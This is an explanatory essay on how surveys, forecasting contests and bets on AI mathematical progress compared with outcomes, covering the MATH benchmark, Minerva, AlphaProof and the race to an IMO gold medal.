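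Hardly any of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between them and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues tested the change in each task among respondents who had estimated the number of years until a 50% chance of success. Excluding extreme answers, the average for publishable theorems moved by less than a tenth of a year. The average for the Putnam came about three years closer, which could easily have been chance. The mathematical forecasts may have changed little because the new chatbots were much more impressive at writing than at proving things.

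Respondents also expected machines to master research mathematics late. In 2023 they expected machines to prove publishable theorems only two years before high-level machine intelligence, and to solve a long-standing problem three years after it. The later date is less contradictory than it looks, because no human worker can be relied on to solve a Millennium Prize Problem either. The organisers also asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in the category "Computer and Mathematical", which includes the respondents' own job.

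### Why the date did not move closer in 2024

In October 2023, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in 2050. In December 2024, they expected it in 2054, even though AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 IMO problems in the meantime.

A change of wording is an unlikely explanation, because the organisers reuse most of their questions from one survey to the next. Todd describes the 2024 question as being about an unsolved problem "like a Millennium problem", which also fits the 2023 text.

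The type of researcher surveyed probably doesn't explain it either. The 2023 survey expanded from two venues to six, but this made no noticeable difference because respondents from the original two held views very similar to those of the rest. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers also held views similar to those of the 2016 respondents.

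Sample size could account for some of the shift. If each respondent in 2024 again saw four of 39 tasks, only about 100 people answered this question. For publishable theorems, the change between 2022 and 2023 had a margin of error of about seven years in either direction. The method of combining answers may also have changed, since AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later waves, and he prefers the median of the curves to the mean. Either the small sample or a change in method could produce a difference of four years.

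The extra four years may therefore mean nothing, but that doesn't explain why the date didn't come much closer. The most likely reason is that respondents saw little connection between contest problems and open ones. Todd made the same mistake in his own forecasts, expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having "genuinely novel insights".

### What happened

AI reached the level of the best Putnam entrants at the end of 2025. In November, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the top human score was 90. But the problems had been public for almost a year, so they could have been in the model's training data.

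The next Putnam, on 6 December 2025, was a cleaner test. Axiom Math, a company that builds theorem-proving systems, received each half of the exam from a proctor after that session had begun. Its system, AxiomProver, wrote Lean proofs for eight of the twelve problems before the exam ended and for the other four afterwards. Eight full solutions are worth 80 points, an excellent score but less than the 90 that won the year before. Someone who applies the contestants' six-hour limit could therefore argue that the milestone was met later, but the survey question did not mention a time limit.

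The milestone for theorems of top-journal standard is harder to date. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics* if a human had submitted it. One such theorem does not meet the milestone, which required AI to produce them "routinely". Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so October is a reasonable date for the whole task.

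On the strictest reading, AI may not have met this milestone yet, because the question required the machine to generate the theorems as well as prove them, and most of these results answered questions that people had already asked. Sullivan made the same objection to the computer proof of the Robbins conjecture in 1997.

The third task is the easiest to judge. Todd dates AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem to September 2026, and the formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Counting from November would hardly change the result. The question also listed less famous problems, so AI may have met the criterion somewhat earlier.

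| Task | Survey | Expected | Happened | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 2016 | 2050 | December 2025 | 0.28 |
| Putnam | 2023 | By 2033 | December 2025 | At least 0.21 |
| Publishable theorems | 2016 | 2060 | October 2026 | 0.24 |
| Publishable theorems | 2023 | 2045 | October 2026 | 0.14 |
| Long-standing problem | 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 | 0.11 |
| Long-standing problem | 2024 | 2054 | September 2026 | 0.06 |

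All of these forecasts were too late. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to take three and a half times as long as it did to reach the Putnam milestone, and four times as long to prove publishable theorems. Simon and Newell's 1957 forecast was off by a similar factor in the opposite direction, as they allowed about a quarter of the time needed for their theorem.

The ratios are worse for later surveys, but this doesn't mean that researchers were getting worse at forecasting. When an event happens 24 years earlier than forecast, the ratio is much lower if the survey took place three years before the event than if it took place ten years before. Still, forecasts would ideally improve as an event gets closer, and the forecasts for a long-standing problem did not.

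The definition of "feasible" makes the errors slightly larger. In 2023 it meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. A task that a laboratory completed in September 2026 was therefore feasible before then, possibly as early as September 2025.

The forecast for high-level machine intelligence gives a rough idea of how likely respondents thought an early solution to a long-standing mathematical problem was. In 2023 they gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If their forecast for the mathematical problem followed a similar curve, with its midpoint three years later, they gave a solution by the end of 2026 somewhat less than a 10% chance. That forecast was badly off, although respondents had not ruled out a solution by then.

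The framing effect does not explain the forecast's error either. For high-level machine intelligence, the fixed-probabilities version gave a wait of 17 years and the fixed-years version gave 34, for a combined wait of 24 years. If the 27-year wait for a long-standing problem split in the same proportions, the two versions would give about 19 and 38 years, and even the shorter wait would end in 2042.

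### Seconds per answer and nothing at stake

A common objection to these surveys is that respondents put little thought into each answer and lose nothing by being wrong. The organisers estimated that the 2023 survey took a median of 16 minutes. They asked each respondent for twelve numbers about tasks, as well as questions about human-level AI, jobs, risks and research priorities. If respondents spent a quarter of their time on the tasks, they spent an average of 20 seconds on each number. The $50 reward did not depend on accuracy, and the published answers were anonymous, so nobody's reputation was at risk.

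Some answers look careless. In 2023, 206 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is inconsistent because an event that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. The organisers removed these answers, about 3% of the total for questions about dates. The framing effects are more serious evidence because they affect the answers that remain. A person with a settled view about when machines will prove publishable theorems should give the same view however the question is put.

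Grace and colleagues concede much of this. They write that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, that experts often forecast poorly, and that the framing effects cast doubt on the accuracy of even the combined answers. They argue that averages of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers know the technology and how it has progressed better than almost anyone else. They recommend using the surveys alongside other evidence, such as trends in computing and the views of professional forecasters. In the first paper, they had also pointed out that respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, so later readers could check how reliable the respondents were.

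Averaging forecasts cancels out errors only if some people guess too early and others too late. In mathematics most of the error was shared, so a larger sample would have given a more precise estimate of the same wrong date. The question about publishable theorems received 31 answers in 2016 and about 250 in 2023, which made the average steadier, but it was still 19 years too late.

Haste doesn't fully explain that shared error either. XPT participants had months to think about and discuss their forecasts, and they also underestimated progress in mathematics.

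## Forecasting contests on the MATH benchmark, 2021 to 2024

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley and one of the creators of MATH, launched a contest that paid people for accurate forecasts of AI progress, which the surveys of AI researchers had not done. The contest asked about scores on a fixed test at fixed dates, the first less than a year away, so forecasters would soon learn how accurate they had been.

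### The contest of August 2021

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded the contest, which ran on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. One of its six questions was about MATH. About 60 to 70 forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would have achieved by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They shared $5,000 in prizes for this question over the four years.

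*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the rules. A system could write out its working before answering and could train on anything except the test problems. The score had to appear in a published paper or an official announcement by an AI laboratory. Steinhardt would settle ambiguous cases.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters' central estimates were 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025.

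These forecasts seemed bold at the time. Steinhardt wrote that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have extended as high as 50%. The newsletter Import AI (2021) had called MATH "unbeatable" in a headline, and at least one person told its creators that the dataset was pointless because models were so far from solving it.

The pessimists also had data. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested models of different sizes, counting size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. Fifteen times the size had therefore bought 1.5 points, or about 1.28 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% takes another

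$$\frac{40 - 6.9}{1.28} \approx 26$$

tenfold increases, which means a model with about $10^{35}$ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same figure, called it impractical, and concluded that large gains would require new algorithms. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, had fewer than $10^{12}$.

On 30 June 2022, the day of the first deadline, Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3%. According to *Language models surprised us* (Cotra and Piper, 2023), the forecasters had expected 12.7% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Minerva had almost reached the score they expected for June 2025. Counting from August 2021, the horizon ratio is about 0.23, close to the ratios for the 2016 survey of AI researchers.

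### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Minerva was a version of PaLM, a general language model that Google released in April 2022. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how PaLM was adapted.

Google's researchers trained PaLM further on a collection of mathematical text, nearly half of it from scientific preprints and nearly half from web pages containing formulas. They kept the mathematical notation, which programs that collect web text for training often strip out, leaving explanations without their equations. The collection held 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest model trained on 26 billion of them.

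They also had the model write out its working. Each prompt began with four solved problems, and the model imitated them by giving its reasoning before its answer. This helps because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If it answers immediately, it must do the whole problem in one step, whereas written working lets it use the results of earlier steps. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had found that written working reduced accuracy, because the models of the time couldn't make good use of it.

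Finally, they took a majority vote. The model solved each problem many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and submitted the most common final answer. If a single solution ends in answer $a$ with probability $p_a$, that answer gets about $k\,p_a$ votes in $k$ solutions, so with enough solutions the answer with the largest $p_a$ wins. The correct answer can therefore win with a probability below one half, as long as each wrong answer is less likely. If the model gets a problem right 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over ten wrong answers, 64 solutions give the right answer about 19 votes and each wrong one four or five. But if the model makes one particular mistake 40% of the time, the vote will almost always pick that mistake with enough solutions.

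| Model | Parameters | One answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 8.8% | – |
| Minerva | 8 billion | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| Minerva | 62 billion | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| Minerva | 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Training on mathematical text added about 25 points to the largest Minerva model's score, and voting among several answers added another 17. Without that training, size and written working had helped little. PaLM was three times as large as GPT-3 but scored 8.8%, which would have made the forecast of 12.7% look reasonable or even high. The smallest Minerva model, about a twentieth of GPT-3's size, beat the forecast with a single answer per problem.

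The extrapolation to $10^{35}$ parameters failed because it assumed that only the model's size would change. The MATH paper contained a clue that the training text mattered more than size. Hendrycks and colleagues had given their GPT-2 models extra training on millions of exercises, and the smallest then did about as well as a model 130 times larger that had not had it.

Published scores also understated progress. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, a model OpenAI had already made public, it scored 19.1%. The best published score was still 6.9%, and the contest counted only published scores. A forecaster who looked up the record in the spring of 2022 would have seen no change in over a year.

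Lewkowycz and colleagues found no evidence that Minerva's score came from memorized answers. They took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved most confidently, searched for the closest matches in the mathematical web pages it was trained on, and found none of the problems there. They also reworded twenty solved problems or changed the numbers, and the model did about as well as before. From a sample of 100 problems, they estimated that 8% of the model's correct answers overall, and 30% at the hardest level, came from faulty reasoning.

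### Whether the forecasters had an excuse

Steinhardt considered several reasons why the forecasters might have done badly even if progress had been predictable. One was that Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which could make a forecast overconfident even if the forecaster was suitably uncertain. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had not used the maximum width on this question, but he said he would have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several curves. He thought it 90% likely that the 50.3% result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

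Low pay is a more plausible excuse. The prizes came to about $80 per person for the MATH question, or $20 for each of the four dates, which pays for little research. Steinhardt later wrote that Hypermind's forecasters seemed either to be not very good at AI questions or not to be trying hard enough.

But he had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Its members used a tool that let them enter a probability distribution of any shape. They gave roughly a one in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be 50.3% or higher, and presumably a much lower chance that this would happen by June 2022. Better pay, a better tool and more knowledge of AI had not led them to expect such fast progress.

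The forecasters were unlucky with the timing. Had the deadline fallen a few days earlier, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and their forecast would have been about six points too high. A single paper decided the result, and Cotra and Piper describe progress on MATH as "lumpy". But an earlier deadline would have helped only the 2022 forecast. The same people had predicted 21% for June 2023 and 31% for June 2024, and Minerva had already passed both.

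The forecasters could have allowed for sudden jumps in scores. When they made their predictions, researchers had tried only a few methods on MATH, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and scores on other new benchmarks had sometimes jumped. One reader of Steinhardt's results gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who looked at such cases might still have guessed about 13% for MATH, while giving a much higher probability to a score of 50%.

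The forecasters may have been wrong because they overestimated how hard the problems were. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Cotra and Piper's article, argued that many MATH problems needed only a standard method, and that the students in the original test had scored badly because they had an hour for 20 problems and no calculator. However, the forecasters could have read the problems and judged their difficulty for themselves.

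Steinhardt believed the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He based this on his surprise at the forecasts and his impression that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, not on any recorded predictions.

### The second round

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023 and the reasoning behind it. The forecast came from a one-hour exercise with his research group. They began by listing ways to improve on Minerva and estimating how much each might add.

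| Possible improvement | Estimated gain in points |
|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among solutions | 8, possibly up to 25 |
| More mathematical training text | About 5 |
| A better-trained version of PaLM | About 4 |
| Better step-by-step working | 3 to 5, possibly 10 |
| A larger model | About 2 |

The first item had the most room for improvement. When Minerva's 62-billion-parameter model made 256 attempts at each problem, it produced at least one correct solution with sound reasoning on at least 68% of problems, but voting picked the right answer on only 43%. A better way of selecting answers could therefore raise the score even if the model got no better at finding solutions.

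Steinhardt expected some of these gains but not others. His median forecast was that a serious attempt by a large organisation would add 21 points, bringing the record to 71%.

He then tried a cruder method. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that rate would bring it to 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he guessed that scores on MATH would rise at 60% of their earlier rate. This also gave 71%.

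There was a chance that nobody would publish anything relevant. Steinhardt counted six record-setting language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at a constant average rate, the chance of a year without one is

$$e^{-1.7} \approx 18\%.$$

He assumed an average of 1.1 papers a year specifically about mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of a year with none. If the two kinds of paper were unrelated, the chance of a year with neither would be 6%. He put the chance of no significant progress at 12%, partly because a bad year for one would probably be a bad year for the other.

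Steinhardt's median was 71% at first. He raised it to 73% after seeing that the median on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was 74%. Hypermind's median was 64.1%. Steinhardt's final distribution had a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%, which made it far wider than the distributions that had failed the year before.

The record on 30 June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reported it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They gave GPT-4 extra training on mathematical text, had it solve each problem many times, and took the most common answer.

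Their paper also contained a higher score that did not count. Lightman and colleagues had trained a second model to judge each step of a solution, using 800,000 labels in which people marked steps as correct, incorrect or unclear. To score a solution, they multiplied the probabilities that each of its $n$ steps was correct:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

One doubtful step can sharply lower a solution's score. Ten steps at 95% each give 60%, but if one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to 13%. Choosing the solution with the highest score raised accuracy to 78.2%. The result was ineligible for the contest because the training labels covered 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems, and the rules forbade training on the test set. It was still scientifically sound, because Lightman and colleagues had set aside the other 500 problems and measured accuracy only on those.

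If it had counted, it would have fallen at about the 64th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. His distribution was wide enough that he would have looked well calibrated whether or not it counted.

Steinhardt's total held up better than his reasoning because his errors partly cancelled out. The improvement he thought most promising, a better way to choose among solutions, added nearly 9 points, but only in the ineligible result. He had overlooked that larger models usually also train on more text. He also had not considered that the next record-holder might do less of something than Minerva had, as Lightman and colleagues did when they gave GPT-4 only 1.5 billion tokens of extra mathematical text. Steinhardt suspected that some of the improvement came from training GPT-4 on its own correct solutions, a step they had intended only to standardise the format.

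In 2023 Steinhardt ranked the forecasters, with Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the AI experts in the XPT, the XPT's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. He had competed in the contest he was judging, and had himself called it "a bit sketchy" to both make and resolve the forecast. The ranking also covered a second benchmark, on which Hypermind did badly. On MATH, the median forecasts from July 2022 missed by 3.4 points for Steinhardt, 4.4 for Metaculus and 5.5 for Hypermind. These gaps are too small to rank anyone on a single result, and Steinhardt thought Hypermind's narrower distribution had done better than his on MATH.

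It was also a rare case in which forecasters overestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Both Steinhardt and Metaculus had expected slightly more than happened.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT was a tournament mainly about threats to humanity, and one of its many short-run questions was about MATH. Its participants were superforecasters and experts, but most of the experts did not specialise in AI. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only nine AI specialists answered a question about the date of advanced AI. The averages for "domain experts" on AI questions may therefore come from very few people.

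The tournament had four stages. Participants made their own forecasts, then revised them in teams, and each team wrote up the main arguments on both sides. The organisers wanted to know whether superforecasters and experts could persuade one another, and to find out in later years whether forecasters who are accurate on short-run questions are also accurate on long-run ones.

The organisers could score questions due in 2024 against what happened, but they had no outcomes for questions about 2050 or 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

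Taking part took far more work than answering a survey. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then waiting more than a week for teammates' feedback, by which time their memory of the reasoning had faded. Another thought written comments were poorly suited to such complicated disagreements. By one reader's account, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out.

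Participants typically submitted their initial forecasts in July 2022 and their final ones in October. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% around the time many of them were making these forecasts. Any who knew about it were giving only a 5% chance to a gain of more than about five points in two years. Steinhardt more charitably suggests that most of them had not heard of Minerva and may have been short of time. If so, they repeated the Hypermind forecasters' mistake a year later, despite having more generous incentives.

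The superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably by the final stage. One participant took the failure of the Hypermind contest "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". The domain experts ended with a median of 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's own median of 80.7% for 2024, and a 95th percentile of 95%.

Even these forecasts were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that superforecasters had given the actual outcome a probability of 9.3%, and domain experts 21.4%. These probabilities correspond to log scores of 3.4 and 2.2 bits. The experts also did better than the superforecasters on the IMO question, though both groups did worse there.

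The experts' advantage may have come from following the news rather than a deeper understanding of AI. They were more likely to know about Minerva when they made their first forecasts, and people tend to adjust too little from their first estimates. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, though, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

On those 38 questions, individual participants in both groups also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. Applied to MATH, with a rise of 2.9 points a month from Minerva's score, such a rule would have predicted 85% for June 2023, which was much too high, and the maximum of 100% by the end of that year. For 2024, however, 100% was closer to the actual result than the experts' median forecast.

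### Saturation and the calculator dispute

MATH became saturated around the middle of 2024, meaning that the best systems scored so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguished between them. *AI's bewildering rate of change*, a short article from 11 July 2024, reports a success rate above 90% but doesn't name a model. Steinhardt had used 90%, the score of the IMO gold medallist in the original test, as a rough figure for expert performance.

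Developers then moved to the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had set aside, now known as MATH-500, and by 2025 the best score was at least 97.3%. This score should be roughly comparable with the earlier ones because Lightman and colleagues call the 500 problems a representative subset, though some people describe them as a selection of the hardest problems.

| Date | Hypermind, August 2021 | Forecasts made in 2022 | Result |
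|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | Hypermind 64.1%, Steinhardt 73%, Metaculus 74% | 69.6% |
| Mid-2024 | 31% | XPT domain experts 80%, Steinhardt 80.7%, Metaculus 83% | Over 90% |
| June 2025 | 52% | Metaculus 88% | At least 97.3% (MATH-500) |

Forecasts made after Minerva were much more accurate than those made before it, mainly because the starting score had risen from 6.9% to 50.3%. They were most accurate for the first year, then underestimated progress again.

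Forecasters also disagreed about whether a model should be allowed to use a calculator. In August 2023, six weeks after the second deadline, researchers reported that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. A reader of Steinhardt's results asked why this score shouldn't count, since nothing in the Metaculus question excluded it.

One of MATH's creators replied that a comment posted at the beginning of 2022 under a different Metaculus question had ruled out calculators, but conceded that the question at issue might not include that restriction. The contests that supplied many of the problems forbid calculators, and the students who provided the human scores had worked by hand. A program can also remove a problem's difficulty. For example, a problem might ask for the smallest positive whole number $n$ for which $n^2 + n + 41$ is not prime.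 A contestant has to notice that $n = 40$ gives $40 \times 41 + 41 = 41^2$, while a program can test each number in turn until it reaches 40, without using that factorization.

The rules that forecasters saw, however, stated only that a model could use "scratch space" and must not train on the test set. Steinhardt himself had listed a calculator among the possible improvements in July 2022, and thought there was about a 50% chance that someone would try one if a laboratory published a paper on mathematics. If the person responsible for resolving the question thought calculators might be relevant, other forecasters could reasonably have thought so too. The restriction makes sense as a way to test reasoning, but it should have been in the rules that forecasters saw.

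Allowing calculators could have made a large difference. Steinhardt's group estimated that about 30% of Minerva's remaining errors were mistakes in calculation, which accounted for some 15 points. Human scores would have risen too, since the IMO gold medallist's errors were all slips in arithmetic. The dispute did not affect the first two results, because the 84.3% score came too late for the 2023 deadline. With calculators allowed, AI had passed the Metaculus median forecast for June 2024 ten months early.

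## Bets and forecasts on an Olympiad gold medal, 2019 to 2026

The rules for MATH were unclear on one point, the use of calculators. A forecast of IMO gold depends on many more points, such as how long the machine may take, what language it receives the problems in, and who marks its proofs. The IMO Grand Challenge, a 2019 proposal to build an AI that could win gold, set rules on most of these points. Later forecasters kept some of those rules and dropped others.

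### The Grand Challenge

Under the proposed rules, the AI receives each problem as a statement in Lean and must return a proof that Lean's kernel can check within ten minutes, about as long as a judge spends on a contestant's solution. The AI has the same time limit as the contestants but may use any amount of computing power. It cannot consult the internet and gets no partial credit. Its developers must release it as open-source software before the first day of the contest so that others can reproduce the result.

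The committee wanted formal proofs to remove any doubt about scoring, but problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof are difficult to state formally. In Rute and Buzzard (2023), a discussion among Lean users, Kevin Buzzard complained that two of the three problems on the first day of the 2023 contest asked contestants to determine a set, and that he had never worked out how to formalise this. A Lean statement that includes the answer gives away part of the problem, but if it leaves a blank, the machine can fill it with "the set of all numbers that have the required property" and prove in one line that this is correct. Five of the six problems in 2025 asked for an answer as well as a proof.

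In 2020, Quanta Magazine called the challenge a moonshot, and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expected Lean to "probably get a zero" in that year's contest. The project then faded. According to Buzzard, in the thread *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (Rute and RexWang, 2024), the project's organiser, Daniel Selsam, lost interest because he had become convinced that informal methods, which write proofs in ordinary language, were the way forward.

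A newer contest, the AIMO Prize, requires models to read the problems in the same form as human contestants and write solutions that a panel of experts can mark. Like the Grand Challenge, it requires openness, and its $5 million grand prize is for an open-source AI.

### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been at the 2008 IMO, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. In November 2021 they looked for an event in the next few years to which they gave different probabilities, and settled on an AI winning IMO gold.

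Christiano published the terms of the bet in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in one of the four years from 2022 to 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more, though he objected to the open-source rule, which he thought could prevent a "yes" resolution even if the technical ability existed.

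Christiano proposed scoring the bet in bits, the unit of the log score, and no money was at stake. A gold would earn Yudkowsky $\log_2(0.16/0.08) = 1$ bit, and no gold would earn Christiano $\log_2(0.92/0.84) \approx 0.13$ bits.

Christiano had first thought that gold by 2025 was out of the question. He raised his estimate the same week, without any new AI result, after reading old problems and looking up how many points gold had required. He later called his first reaction a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field.

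Many IMO problems turned out to be "bashable", meaning that a long routine calculation can solve them. In geometry, a program can give every point coordinates and turn each condition into an equation. For example, the line through points 1 and 2 is perpendicular to the line through points 3 and 4 when

$$(x_1 - x_2)(x_3 - x_4) + (y_1 - y_2)(y_3 - y_4) = 0.$$

The theorem then becomes a statement about polynomials, which standard software can often check. Contestants seldom have time for this, so these problems can be hard for people but easy for a machine. Christiano expected the same to be true of inequalities in three variables and many equations in whole numbers.

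Christiano's estimate was also higher because a machine could get lucky, since it needs only one contest with suitable problems and a low threshold for gold. He went through the contests from 2011 to 2020 and considered how a very strong theorem prover would have done in each. Gold looked unlikely in four of them, difficult but possible in another four, and plausible in 2011 and 2015. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition thought 2015 was favourable because its five easiest problems included two on geometry, an equation in whole numbers and a functional equation, so a specialised program might have scored 35 points with no hope of solving problem 6, which was on combinatorics (counting and arranging things).

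Christiano's estimate stayed low because someone also had to build the prover. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, since it has little economic value, and he saw almost no trend to extrapolate. In 2025 he estimated that solving only the kinds of problem he had thought within reach is enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years. Over four contests, the chance of at least one such year is between

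$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%.$$

His 8% therefore implies that he saw between a one in seven and a one in four chance that a good enough system would exist, even if it were ready for all four contests.

Low investment can also support the opposite conclusion, because a neglected field can move quickly once a rich company takes an interest. Yudkowsky gave few reasons for his 16%, and said he would have to look into it before being confident of a higher figure. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's expectations were more spread out in general. Another commenter thought most people working on deep learning would give a figure above 16%, and one offered 30% on intuition alone.

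### Other forecasts from 2022

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study AI progress, offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who expected very advanced AI soon. Their terms listed milestones for 2026, including gold under the Grand Challenge on problems that were clearly not in the training data. The other milestones were a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator, a score above 80% on each of the 57 subjects in the general-knowledge test MMLU, and a billion-dollar training run for a single model.

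Barnett conceded less than a year later. He did not think he had already lost, but he thought he very likely would, and that he could win only on a technicality. Besiroglu also paid, though Barnett had not asked him to concede. One of the winners accepted the money on condition that he could return it if he turned out to have lost the bet.

Barnett conceded mostly because the outlook had changed for items on the list other than the Olympiad. GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% on MMLU, though Barnett doubted that it had passed 80% in every subject. AI did pass 90% on MATH in 2024, but no system won gold on the Grand Challenge's terms by the end of 2025, so Barnett would have won a bet on that milestone alone.

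In 2022, XPT participants also forecast when AI would win IMO gold. Domain experts gave an 8.6% chance of gold by 2025, close to Christiano's figure, while superforecasters gave 2.3%, the lowest estimate from the period covered here. The median expert expected gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, which gives horizon ratios of roughly 0.4 and 0.2. Minerva's success on MATH was a weaker guide to IMO performance because the IMO requires proofs.

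### AlphaProof's silver medal

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that its systems had solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 points, one short of gold. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, a two-time IMO gold medallist, marked the solutions.

AlphaProof solved three of the four. People first translated the problems into Lean. Where a problem asked for an answer, a language model proposed candidates, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. It built proofs from Lean steps and had been trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthened the choices that led to proofs Lean accepted. For hard problems, it also trained on easier variants.

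Lean's check helps with finding a proof as well as grading it, because the system can stop searching once a proof passes. As Jason Rute explained in the 2024 thread, a system that works only in ordinary language has no such signal and may have to generate many solutions and take a vote. Voting works for short answers, as it did for Minerva, but it is hard to apply to proofs because two correct proofs seldom look alike.

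The fourth problem was on geometry, and a separate program called AlphaGeometry 2 solved it in a formal language designed for that subject.

AlphaProof's most impressive result was its solution to problem 6, an algebra problem that almost no contestant solved. People would usually prove general facts about the function in the question. According to Epoch AI, AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly to build a long case-by-case argument. The organisers' guide for markers contains seven solutions to the problem, and none resembles AlphaProof's. The two problems AlphaProof failed to solve, 3 and 5, were both on combinatorics and could not be solved by repeatedly applying a given property.

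This was close to what Christiano had predicted a prover could do. He had defined the "hardest problem" as problem 6, or as problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The exception applied in 2024, so AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 did not count as solving the hardest problem. AlphaProof had also taken up to three days, and would have missed the time limit for either part of the bet.

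### Prices before the 2025 contest

Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, opened a question on the bet in 2022. Early on, one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. The trader thought the trade was a very good one but complained that the stake would be tied up for years. Even 40% was far above Christiano's and Yudkowsky's estimates.

The price on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* rose 20 points when news came of AlphaProof's silver, and 30 points when OpenAI announced a model in September 2024 that reasons at length before answering. Neither rise lasted, and shortly before the 2025 contest the price was 45%, not much higher than that trader had left it three years earlier.

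Another Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest. Its price moved away from the right answer as the contest approached. It fell from 69% when 142 people had traded to 52% when 216 had, then to 44% around the start of July and 38% about a week before the contest. Traders may have lost confidence because general models did poorly on the 2025 USAMO, the American national olympiad, and because there had been almost no news about AlphaProof for a year.

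Metaculus asked about narrower events. Early in 2025, the median date on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024) was December 2025, with a 25% chance of it happening before the end of June. (An LLM is a large language model.) By early July the median was 10 January 2026, and for an open-source AI it was 21 June 2026. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) gave a 17% chance that the AIMO grand prize would be won in 2025. Its figures for the possible years added up to almost 109%, so they are only approximate.

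Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. It also gave a 60% chance that at least one general language model would solve three problems, for a bronze or silver medal, and a 5% chance that one would either solve problem 3 or 6 or find a notably creative solution.

### The gold medals of July 2025

On Saturday 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems, for 35 points, the minimum for gold. On Monday, Google announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model called Deep Think.

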